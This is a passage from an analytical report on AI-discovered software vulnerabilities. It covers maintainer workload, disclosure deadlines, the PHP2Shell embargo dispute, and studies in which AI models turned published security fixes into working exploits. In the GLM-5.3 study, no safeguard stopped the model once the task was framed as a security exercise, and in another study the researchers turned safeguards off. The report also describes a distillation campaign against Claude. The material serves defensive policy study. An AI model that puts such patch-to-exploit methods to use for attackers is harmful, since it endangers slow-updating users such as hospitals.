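A developer can respond by sending maintainers fewer reports. In its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic promises to pace reports to suit maintainers, and to have people review them and attach suggested fixes where possible. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft went further, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This spares maintainers a great deal of reading, but somebody still has to check the findings, and Anthropic's dashboard suggests that people who can do so are already scarce.

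Reports can also include more of the evidence that a maintainer would otherwise have to produce. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because of the minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the flaws and proposed patches. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar view from Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library. Arapov called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier appalling, but rated Anthropic's, including its unedited ones, as good as human-written reports and sometimes better, particularly when a working exploit comes with them.

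OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, skips the human review. Maintainers who sign up get free scans by the company's strongest models and receive the results directly. Before the launch, professional security testers assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. That is a much better result than curl's, but Claude had rated all of these findings as severe, and they were judged by testers rather than maintainers.

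The service gives maintainers some of what they would get from having the model. They can tell Anthropic which parts of the software to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want. Anthropic scans again later for new flaws and any it missed. Maintainers still can't ask follow-up questions or search whatever they like. The usual 90-day deadline doesn't apply unless Anthropic later validates the finding.

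OSS Scanner is least useful to projects that are struggling. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for established, important projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Larder is important enough to qualify, but if its two volunteers are already behind, an unreviewed bundle of 45 findings would put them further behind.

Money might help maintainers more. In August Anthropic set up the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in Claude credits (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). According to TNW (2026), the grants will support patching in widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. However, credits pay for a model's work, not for the time volunteers spend reviewing it. Anthropic also supports Alpha-Omega, an open-source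 security project that helps maintainers sort through reports. Lbath and colleagues would like funders to pay for review and patches before more discovery, which seems right because findings are piling up at those stages.

### Whether machine-written patches hold up

If models could write reliable patches, developers could send maintainers fixes instead of bug reports, which would remove much of the maintainers' burden. Results so far are mixed, partly because the available figures measure different things.

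Google's CodeMender had 72 security fixes accepted into open-source projects by October 2025. This shows that maintainers will accept machine-written patches, but the success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many they rejected. Maintainers merged 69% of Patch the Planet's patches. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that finds and repairs flaws for partner organisations, has the most impressive figure in the survey, with partners later undoing only 0.53% of its fixes. But partners undo a fix only after noticing something wrong with it, so a patch that left part of a vulnerability open would count as a success until someone found the rest.

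1Password, which makes password software, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches Are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.*, published by its research unit in August 2026. The researchers had two public models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. They excluded 400 attempts and graded the rest. In 54% of cases the patch failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both, and only 17% of the patches fixed the flaw robustly.

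Critics attacked both the grading and the set-up. Flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that, by the paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects it was supposed to catch. That is a serious fault, although a grader that misses defects would normally make patches look better than they are. The complaint about the set-up seems stronger. The researchers used default settings and cost limits, and the models sometimes had wrong information about the cause of the flaw. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* acknowledges feedback that these limits may have held the tools back, and suggests testing whether stronger checks would change the results.

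The studies conflict less than they seem to, because 1Password graded nearly everything the models wrote for six hard cases, while the Defense Factory's rate covers only fixes that had already passed its own checks. A model that writes many bad patches can still be useful if reliable checks reject them. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend at least two automatic checks, one that tries to trigger the original bug again and one that runs the program's existing tests to see if anything else broke. They add that a patch can pass both and still not be ready to use. People make mistakes in patches too. A 2017 study by Li and Paxson, which the survey cites, examined 4,080 security fixes and found that about 7% did not fully remove the flaw.

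Curl's experience is probably more typical for maintainers. Several of its 45 reports came with proposed patches, a few of them almost exactly right. More often, someone on the team had to work through the long report and write the fix.

Access to the model helps maintainers fix the bugs it finds. Ben Asher and colleagues expect maintainers to know best how to build automatic checks for their own code. A maintainer who can run the model can add those checks and have the model try again when a patch fails, while one who gets a finished patch by email can only accept it, reject it or repair it by hand.

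### How much is lost without the tool

Any estimate of how much maintainers lose by not having the model is rough, because nobody has compared similar projects given the same findings with and without it. The loss seems small when reports are few and carefully chosen. Recipients of reports from Big Sleep and Project Zero fixed more than nine in ten of the reported bugs without the finder's tools or skills. It is harder to count what they missed, such as similar, unreported mistakes elsewhere in the code.

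When reports arrive by the thousand, much more of the benefit is lost, probably more because projects lack people to handle them than because they lack the model. Mozilla fixed most of a large batch of unchecked reports without running the model that produced them, and curl handled 30 problems in under two weeks, because both had people ready to do the work. A model could help a small project sort reports and draft patches, but its maintainers would still have to decide which changes to trust. Larder's volunteers would get nearly all the benefit from one report with a tested two-line patch, but if they received 45 long reports in a single email, they might not reach the one about the unchecked number for months.

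## How long a reported bug can stay secret

While the report about Larder's unchecked number is in the volunteers' inbox, the hospital keeps running the program, and its technicians don't know about the serious flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the company that found the flaw stays quiet and hopes the volunteers publish a fix before anyone else finds it.

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the company will publish the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. It gives the volunteers a strong reason to act and limits how long users can be exposed without knowing it. Once the flaw is public, the hospital can switch off the scan program or refuse compressed files from outside, even if there is no patch. But attackers learn about the flaw too. The right length for a deadline depends on how quickly maintainers can write fixes and how soon somebody else would find the same flaw.

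### From full disclosure to 90 days

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, passed private reports of flaws on to vendors. In its early years it usually published nothing until a vendor had a fix, and some vendors took a very long time. Many researchers turned to *full disclosure*, publishing every detail at once, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. This embarrassed vendors into acting and warned users, but it also helped attackers. As a compromise, CERT/CC began in 2000 to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch.

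Google's Project Zero, founded in 2014, gave vendors 90 days to fix a bug before it published the details, and many other finders adopted the same period. Under a rule added in 2021, if a vendor releases a patch within the 90 days, Project Zero waits until 30 days after the patch to publish the technical details, so that users have time to install it.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a bug exists about a week after reporting it. It names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. The announcement is mainly for companies that build other people's code into their own products. For example, the vendor of the hospital's scan program would learn that a fix for Larder was coming and could plan to include it.

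Attackers can also learn from the announcement where to look. This helps them little with Windows, since everyone already assumes it has undiscovered flaws. It may help them more with a small library like Larder, because an attacker with a capable model could search all of its code. Google included Big Sleep's findings in the trial, so this concern already applies to flaws that AI finds.

### Anthropic's new deadlines

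On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced much shorter disclosure deadlines for vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines.

| | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
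| Silence from the maintainer before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Suppose Anthropic reports Larder's flaw as high-severity on 4 January 2027. If the volunteers have not replied by 19 January, Anthropic will try to bring in a coordinator, an organisation that puts finders in touch with vendors. The deadline is 3 February. If the volunteers release a patch on 1 February, Anthropic will normally publish the full details on 3 March. The hospital takes three months to install an update, so it would still be running the old version for about two months after that.

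The periods are targets, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows many exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are already using the flaw. If the two sides disagree about severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's view, which can turn a 30-day deadline into a 45-day one. Anthropic may wait longer than 30 days after a patch if the fix is unusually hard to install or the software is very widely used, and it may publish sooner if the details are already out. There is no fixed date for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, or for flaws that need a change to a shared technical standard, so Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

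The largest exception covers findings that nobody has reviewed, including everything from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the announcement gives no deadline for these. More than 60% of the reports Anthropic had sent by early November went to maintainers without review. If that continues, the new deadlines will apply to a minority of its reports, though reviewed reports are more often serious.

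Anthropic had not kept strictly to its old deadline either. About three weeks after it launched its public dashboard in May, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings more than 90 days old and still unpublished, with another 168 due to pass 90 days within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding high- and critical-severity reports past their deadline. It is now giving maintainers 30 more days and then plans to publish the reports on the dashboard. The delay spared maintainers some pressure but left users without a warning that the policy had promised them.

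### Other finders' rules

By contrast, OpenAI responded to the same trend by setting no default deadline in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), though it reserves the right to publish, for example when it sees a public interest in doing so. It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, and thought maintainers would need longer to deal with them. Anthropic agrees that maintainers are under pressure but thinks bugs will not stay secret long enough to give them more time.

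The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, allows a bug to stay secret for 120 days. The Linux kernel's developers have gone further than Anthropic and no longer treat a bug as secret if someone found it with AI.

| Who sets the rule | Usual limit on secrecy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | No fixed limit |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days |
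| Google Project Zero (2025 policy) | 90 days, but the bug's existence is public after about a week |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| Linux kernel developers | None for bugs found with AI |

### How often two people find the same bug

Anthropic justifies the change mainly by pointing to *rediscovery*, in which a second party independently finds a flaw that someone else has kept secret. The company reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but it has not published a rate.

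The best-known older estimate comes from a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart at the research institute RAND. As Lbath and colleagues summarise it, other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, someone else is unlikely to find a given bug within 90 days. However, the estimate covers flaws that people found and kept secret before language models could search for them, so it may be a poor guide to bugs that anyone can now find by asking a public model to read the code.

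Reports from open-source projects in 2026 suggest a much higher rate. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that separate groups using language models were reporting the same issues while those issues were still secret. In May, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in the widely used file-sharing program Samba more than once. Bagnall added that the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways. This is what one would expect if the models are converging on real flaws rather than repeating the same mistakes.

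Far more people are also looking for bugs. Lbath and colleagues found that public vulnerability records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and that 70% of the credits went to people who had never been credited before. Even if each finder worked just as before, so many people would find the same bugs more often.

These figures mostly count people who reported what they found, and a second honest report does users little harm. How often attackers rediscover a flaw matters more for secrecy, and the evidence on that is less alarming. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their public record. Each year from 2022 to mid-2026, between 24% and 30% of these flaws were in the catalogue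 on or before the day the record appeared, with no upward trend. That share would probably have risen if attackers were finding many more secret flaws on their own. But the catalogue covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and the 2026 figures stop in July, before the strongest open-weight models came out.

### Linux stops keeping AI-found bugs secret

In May 2026, the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, were revising their instructions for reporting security bugs. In a message reproduced by Peisach (2026) in *Documentation*, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, suggested treating any security bug found by AI as public. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the long-time developer Willy Tarreau wrote the new instructions, released with version 7.1.

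The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now says that anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". An older version of the documentation made an exception to private reporting for bugs that were trivial to find, such as those a widely available scanning tool would turn up. The new text in effect extends that exception to bugs found with AI.

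Reporters describe the bug in public but still withhold the *reproducer*, the input or program that triggers it, which maintainers can ask for privately. This slows down an attacker who cannot build a reproducer from the description, though a capable model may be able to. Developers release a fix for a publicly known bug as soon as they have one, but they will hold back a fix for a secret bug for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that large users can prepare.

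The rule is partly meant to save work. Tom's Hardware reports Torvalds's complaint that AI-found bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. People who write to a private list cannot see earlier reports, so maintainers end up sorting duplicates and pointing reporters to fixes that are weeks old. The rule might therefore be justified even if attackers rarely found the same bugs. Linux developers have not published a count of bugs found by more than one party.

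The rule also applies regardless of which model found the bug. That makes sense for a bug that thousands of people could already find with a public model. But a restricted model may find bugs that no public model can, and publishing those immediately would reveal them to attackers who could not yet find them themselves. Anthropic's 30 days suit those bugs better, at least until other developers have equally capable models.

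### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published in August 2026, took the more traditional view that the details of a flaw should stay private until a fixed version exists. Two months later the foundation had great trouble following this advice.

On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The Hacker News credits the discovery to researchers at OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Calif. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties had reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

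Details of the PHP2Shell flaws leaked on 20 October, one day before the patches and two days before the planned disclosure. Someone had already tried to use the flaws on 17 October against MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy machines, according to an Amazon finding quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches were released. Hundreds of websites went offline while their owners waited for the fix or installed it.

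The PHP Foundation then accused Chainguard, a company that supplies hardened versions of open-source software, of breaking the *embargo*, the agreed period of secrecy, after Chainguard gave its customers fixes early (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early fixes, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. A supplier that hears rumours of attacks has a reason to protect its own customers first, but each early fix makes the secret harder for everyone else to keep.

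The attackers behind the attempt of 17 October may have rediscovered the flaws, but a leak could equally explain it, because several organisations knew the details by then. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, also point out that Amazon was unsure whether the attempts would have worked on real systems, and that there is no evidence the attackers used AI.

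PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). At the time, nobody knew how to use it to run code, and every proposed fix seemed likely to break existing software or cause other problems. The security team, which worked by consensus, started and abandoned the repair several times. The repair became urgent only in August 2026, after a review by AI companies. The three reports therefore show how many capable searchers now examine the same important code, not that AI makes deeply hidden flaws easy to find.

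The case can also support either side of the argument about deadlines. With no firm date to meet, the team left a dangerous flaw in place for about two years. But a 30-day deadline starting in August would have run out by the end of September, three weeks before the fix was ready, and a 14-day extension would have ended by mid-October. Publishing the details then would have shown attackers how to break into servers that nobody could yet patch. Anthropic's policy has an exception for unusually complex repairs, and PHP would surely have asked for it.

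### What a shorter deadline buys

In a simple model, a secret flaw has the same chance of being rediscovered every day. If the chance over a full year is *r*, the chance within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365).

| Chance in a year | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (the RAND estimate) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 50% (assumed) | 5.5% | 8.2% | 16% | 20% |
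| 80% (assumed) | 12% | 18% | 33% | 41% |

At the old rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent about one rediscovery per hundred flaws, which hardly seems worth the trouble for maintainers. At 50% a year, the same cut would prevent about ten. The 80% row roughly matches Samba's experience if all of its duplicate reports arrived within 90 days of the first, but Bagnall did not give the timing.

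The chance that someone else finds the same bug probably varies over time. When a new model comes out, many people run it on the same popular projects in the same week. If most duplicate discoveries happen within a day or two, as Linux's developers describe, a bug kept secret for 30 days is nearly as likely to be found by someone else as one kept secret for 90. Same-day discoveries therefore support the Linux rule much better than they support a 30-day deadline. The 30-day deadline makes most sense if rediscovery is common but spread over weeks.

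The table also leaves out what happens if the deadline passes without a fix. Suppose Larder's volunteers would need 80 days to fix a flaw at their normal pace. At 50% a year, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw in that time is about 14%. If the volunteers meet a 30-day deadline instead, the chance falls to 5.5%. If they miss it, the company publishes the flaw and the chance that an attacker can learn of it rises to 100%. On these numbers, the shorter deadline reduces the average risk only if the volunteers meet it in more than about nine cases out of ten.

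That calculation is crude. It treats every rediscovery as dangerous, which makes secrecy look worse than it is, because many second finders would report the flaw. It also ignores the benefit of a public warning, which would let the hospital protect itself. It covers only flaws that take between 30 and 90 days to fix. Flaws fixed within 30 days meet either deadline, and for flaws that nobody will fix, the shorter deadline only alerts both users and attackers sooner. Still, the calculation suggests that a deadline helps mainly by making fixes arrive sooner, and that publishing an unfixed flaw on time is a poor substitute for a faster fix.

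### Whether volunteers can meet 30 days

Volunteers may not be able to work that fast. Going by the November totals on Anthropic's dashboard, at least 967 of the reports the company had sent by late May had gone more than five months without a known fix. Companies with paid engineers are often slow too. Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative cases. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

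That record can also support an argument for shorter deadlines. The medians are just below the programme's 120-day limit year after year, which suggests that vendors work to the deadline. Google's Chrome team fixes outside reports much faster, in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and takes only 16 to 26 days when the report names an AI system as the finder. But Chrome has a large paid staff and can send updates straight to its users. Larder has two volunteers with other jobs, and a shorter deadline would not give them more time to work on fixes.

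Anthropic replies that it will make each fix less work, mainly by continuing to pace its reports and attach suggested fixes. Some maintainers can also get six months of its Claude Ultra subscription for free. The pacing matters most, because a 30-day deadline for one well-explained flaw is much easier to meet than thirty such deadlines at once.

These measures probably make 30 days reasonable for an active project that receives a few good reports. They help much less with projects that never answer. For those, a longer deadline would mostly extend the time users don't know they are exposed, and bringing in an outside coordinator after 15 days may be more useful than the deadline itself. The hardest cases are projects like Larder, whose maintainers are willing but slow. Anthropic will have to either keep granting them extensions, which would leave the real deadline closer to the old one, or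 publish flaws that the maintainers are still trying to fix. The first 30-day deadlines under the new policy expire on 31 January 2027.

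## What a published fix tells an attacker

Suppose Larder's volunteers meet their deadline and publish the two-line repair. The hospital will need another three months to install it. Until then, anyone can find the flaw by comparing the new version of Larder with the old one. Security engineers call this an *N-day*, a publicly known flaw that remains unfixed on some machines. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, thinks the main danger from AI-found flaws lies in this gap before installation, not in the published code.

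Open-source developers often add a fix to the public source code before they release a version that contains it, and the release may come days or weeks later. Attackers can therefore study the fix before users have an update to install.

### How much to disclose

A developer can tell the public that a flaw exists, publish the fix, or publish the full technical details.

| What the developer publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
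|---|---|---|
| That a named product has a flaw | Time to plan for an update, or to switch the product off | A place to search |
| The fix | A way to remove the flaw | The location of the flaw, and often its nature |
| Full technical details | Help in checking for past attacks and finding similar mistakes | Most of the work of understanding the flaw, already done |

In its early announcements, Project Zero discloses only that a flaw exists, while Anthropic usually publishes full details some weeks after a patch. Waiting those weeks makes sense if an attacker who has only the fix still has a lot of work to do.

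Attackers often used to need a month or more to turn a published fix into an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant of 25 flaws exploited after a fix was available, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Researchers had automated some of the work of turning patches into exploits as early as 2008, but the process remained slow and needed scarce specialists.

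### Exploits within hours

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Each model had to crash the old version without crashing the repaired one, then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file.

Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and working exploits for eight. Its first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a public model, produced 11 crashes but only two exploits. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to ship these fixes in a Firefox release after they appeared in public source code, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had exploits well before ordinary users could install the fixes.

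The test was easier than a real attack. The researchers told the models which code changes were security fixes, and they ran the engine on its own, without the rest of the browser and its protections. They also turned off the public models' safeguards. A real attacker would still have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

To test whether keeping source code private protects software, Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. They gave the models only what an attacker could get on the day of the patch, including Microsoft's short public advisories. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, and no other model built any. These flaws help only attackers who can already run programs on the machine, but the result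 shows that a fix and an advisory can reveal a flaw even when the source code is private.

The experiment also casts doubt on the ratings that administrators use to decide which fixes to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

### An open-weight model against six Firefox releases

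Few attackers could use Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. In a separate comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked it the strongest open-weight model for security work.

The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, some simple tools and the information public on the day of that release. The model had to work out which upcoming changes repaired security flaws. It succeeded if it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords.

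GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including early trials and building a realistic test environment, so the first attacker to try this might pay much more than $1,000. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, though the researchers had described it to the model as a security exercise.

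The six-out-of-six result counts releases, not attempts, and all six releases came from one browser within six weeks. Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. They do not treat these failures as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand a better model or better instructions.

The published fixes also gave GLM-5.3 only part of what it needed to attack the most recent releases, where it combined a flaw revealed by a fix with a second, unpublished flaw. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model found this second flaw again in every attempt. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

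Browser attacks commonly need more than one flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that some of the bugs it lists would be useful only to an attacker who had already broken into another part of the browser. One fix therefore often reveals only part of an attack, but that may be enough if a model can find the rest by itself. It is hard to tell how much the fixes contributed in Epoch's study without results from the same model when it cannot see them.

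### How long machines stay unrepaired

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Organisations with many kinds of software install updates much more slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite a report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. They also cite a 2019 study in which a patch for programs on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

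Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, is fast by the standards of large organisations. According to Xiao and colleagues, it typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled machines, and it forces a restart only on day 11. That is still slower than building an exploit, which can take a day. According to Lbath and colleagues, though, real attacks do not yet seem to have sped up to match.

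### More fixes, more hints

A published fix protects the people who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to everyone else. A restricted model increases both effects because it produces more fixes.

Suppose the hospital's programs receive two security fixes a week in total, and the hospital takes 13 weeks to install each one. At any moment, about 26 flaws are public but still unpatched on its machines. If restricted models help vendors publish ten fixes a week instead, that number rises to 130. Suppose also that an attacker with a weaker model has a 1% chance of turning any one fix into a working exploit. The chance of succeeding with at least one of *n* fixes is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 23% with 26 fixes and 73% with 130.

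These numbers are invented, and real fixes vary in how useful they are to an attacker and aren't independent of each other. But the number of fixes has already increased greatly. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release after testing Mythos Preview. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using AI to find and fix hundreds of security bugs in Chrome. TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 1,072 fixed across two consecutive versions.

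Larder's patch lets an attacker use a flaw that a weaker model might never have found. The attacker therefore gets some benefit from the restricted model without having access to it, even though the patch does not give a weaker model the ability to find the next flaw. This complicates the premise that releasing a model's findings does not release the capability that produced them.

Even if nobody had published a fix, the hospital's machines would still have the flaws, and an attacker with a strong enough model could find them. Publishing fixes helps people who update quickly but, for a time, puts slow updaters at greater risk. That extra risk is largest while attackers' models can understand a fix but cannot find the flaw without it. As those models get better at finding flaws on their own, attackers learn less from the fixes, and leaving flaws unfixed becomes more dangerous.

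### Faster and automatic updates

The most direct response is to shorten the gap, which browser makers have been doing for years. Google cut it from 35 days to 15 and then moved to weekly security updates, which delivered fixes 3.5 days sooner on average, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* explains that full Chrome versions now come out every two weeks, partly to shorten the gap further. Firefox also ships weekly updates.

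If developers publish a fix at a random time in a weekly cycle, it waits an average of three and a half days for the next release, even if it needs no more testing. Google has been testing two security releases a week, which would reduce the average to 42 hours. GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours. More frequent releases reduce how many people are exposed and for how long, but they do not ensure that the fix reaches users before an attack does.

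Users must also install the developer's fix. Android Authority points out that people put off restarting their browsers to avoid interrupting what they are doing. Installing updates silently helps, though perhaps less than expected. Lbath and colleagues cite older research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which half had the fix after 27 days with silent updates and after 41 days with manual ones.

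Automatic updates can also break something that used to work. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* says that Chrome provides temporary settings for organisations when a change may cause compatibility problems. A hospital has more reason than most to test an update before installing it, since a scan program that stops working could delay treatment. Medical devices and industrial machinery can often be updated only during fixed maintenance periods. KIberblick reports that Epoch's researchers were especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

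### Withholding details, batching and fixing quietly

Mozilla keeps its records of fixed security bugs private until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). This takes little effort and denies attackers a ready-made explanation of the bugs. But Mythos Preview built its eight Firefox exploits without the advisories or anything from those private records. Withholding details probably still slows down people with weaker tools. It also makes defenders wait longer for information that could help them recognise an attack or find the same mistake in their own code.

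A vendor can also release many fixes together, as Microsoft does on the second Tuesday of each month. Administrators then have one update to test and one restart to arrange. But a finished fix may wait weeks for the release date, and somebody else may find the same flaw in that time. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that one person could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

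For open-source software, releasing fixes in batches can be worse than releasing each one separately, because attackers can read the fixes in the public code while users wait for the release. Ament and colleagues advise against patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

Some developers publish a fix without saying that it concerns security. OpenBSD called the repair of its 27-year-old flaw a reliability fix. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, and ten of those patches had no public advisory. Leaving this information out may have worked well when an attacker needed an expert to read through thousands of ordinary changes. According to KIberblick, Mozilla had also presented the fixes in Epoch's study as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 still recognised which ones mattered. KIberblick also mentions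 that someone scanned a security fix ten minutes after a maintainer of the programming language OCaml proposed it.

Quiet fixes are a serious problem for the hospital, whose technicians cannot install everything at once and need to know what is urgent. If attackers' models can recognise a security fix and busy administrators cannot, an uninformative description mostly hides the danger from the people it threatens. Mozilla has become more open in one respect. Braun and Kerschbaumer write that it now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw it finds itself, instead of grouping them together as it used to.

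### Keeping the fix private until release

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship. Doing so would have kept GLM-5.3 from getting the hints it used against Firefox. But this is hard for open-source projects, because outsiders normally review and test changes in public, and a fix checked by fewer people is more likely to be wrong. Lbath and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to ship fixes before their code is public.

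Keeping a fix private also hides it only until release day. Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits without the source code, using the finished software, advisories and other material public that day. Keeping the fix private would do little for Larder. The two volunteers can publish their change and the new version within the same hour, but the hospital will still take three months to install the new version.

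Machines that cannot update quickly need protection that does not depend on timely patches. Anthropic recommends measures such as safer default settings, stronger login checks and detailed logs. Xiao and colleagues also propose that developers rewrite critical components in programming languages that rule out many memory errors, which would leave fewer flaws to patch but could take years. Until then, the hospital can protect itself from Larder's flaw only if its technicians know that their scan program uses Larder.

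## Whether published findings let others copy the model's skill

An attacker who works out Larder's flaw from the volunteers' patch has copied one finding. To copy the model's skill, a rival would need a model that can find new flaws in other libraries without a patch to study. Published findings might help a rival build one in three ways.

| What the findings serve as | What the rival gains | What would show it |
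|---|---|---|
| Training material | A model that learns from the findings how to do the same work | After training on the findings, the model finds more new flaws than an identical model without that training |
| A pointer | The place to look | The model spots a flaw when someone shows it the right code, but misses it when searching the whole project |
| Proof of possibility | Knowledge that the task can be done | A rival starts or expands an effort because of an announcement, and succeeds |

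Published findings could pass on the model's skill if others can use them to train their own models. A finding that only points to a flaw helps others with that one flaw. Evidence that a model can find such flaws gives rivals only a reason to try to build one themselves.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with answers collected from someone else's model, and gain some of that model's skill without paying for the research behind it.

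In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using tools, and sometimes asked for its reasoning as well as its answers.

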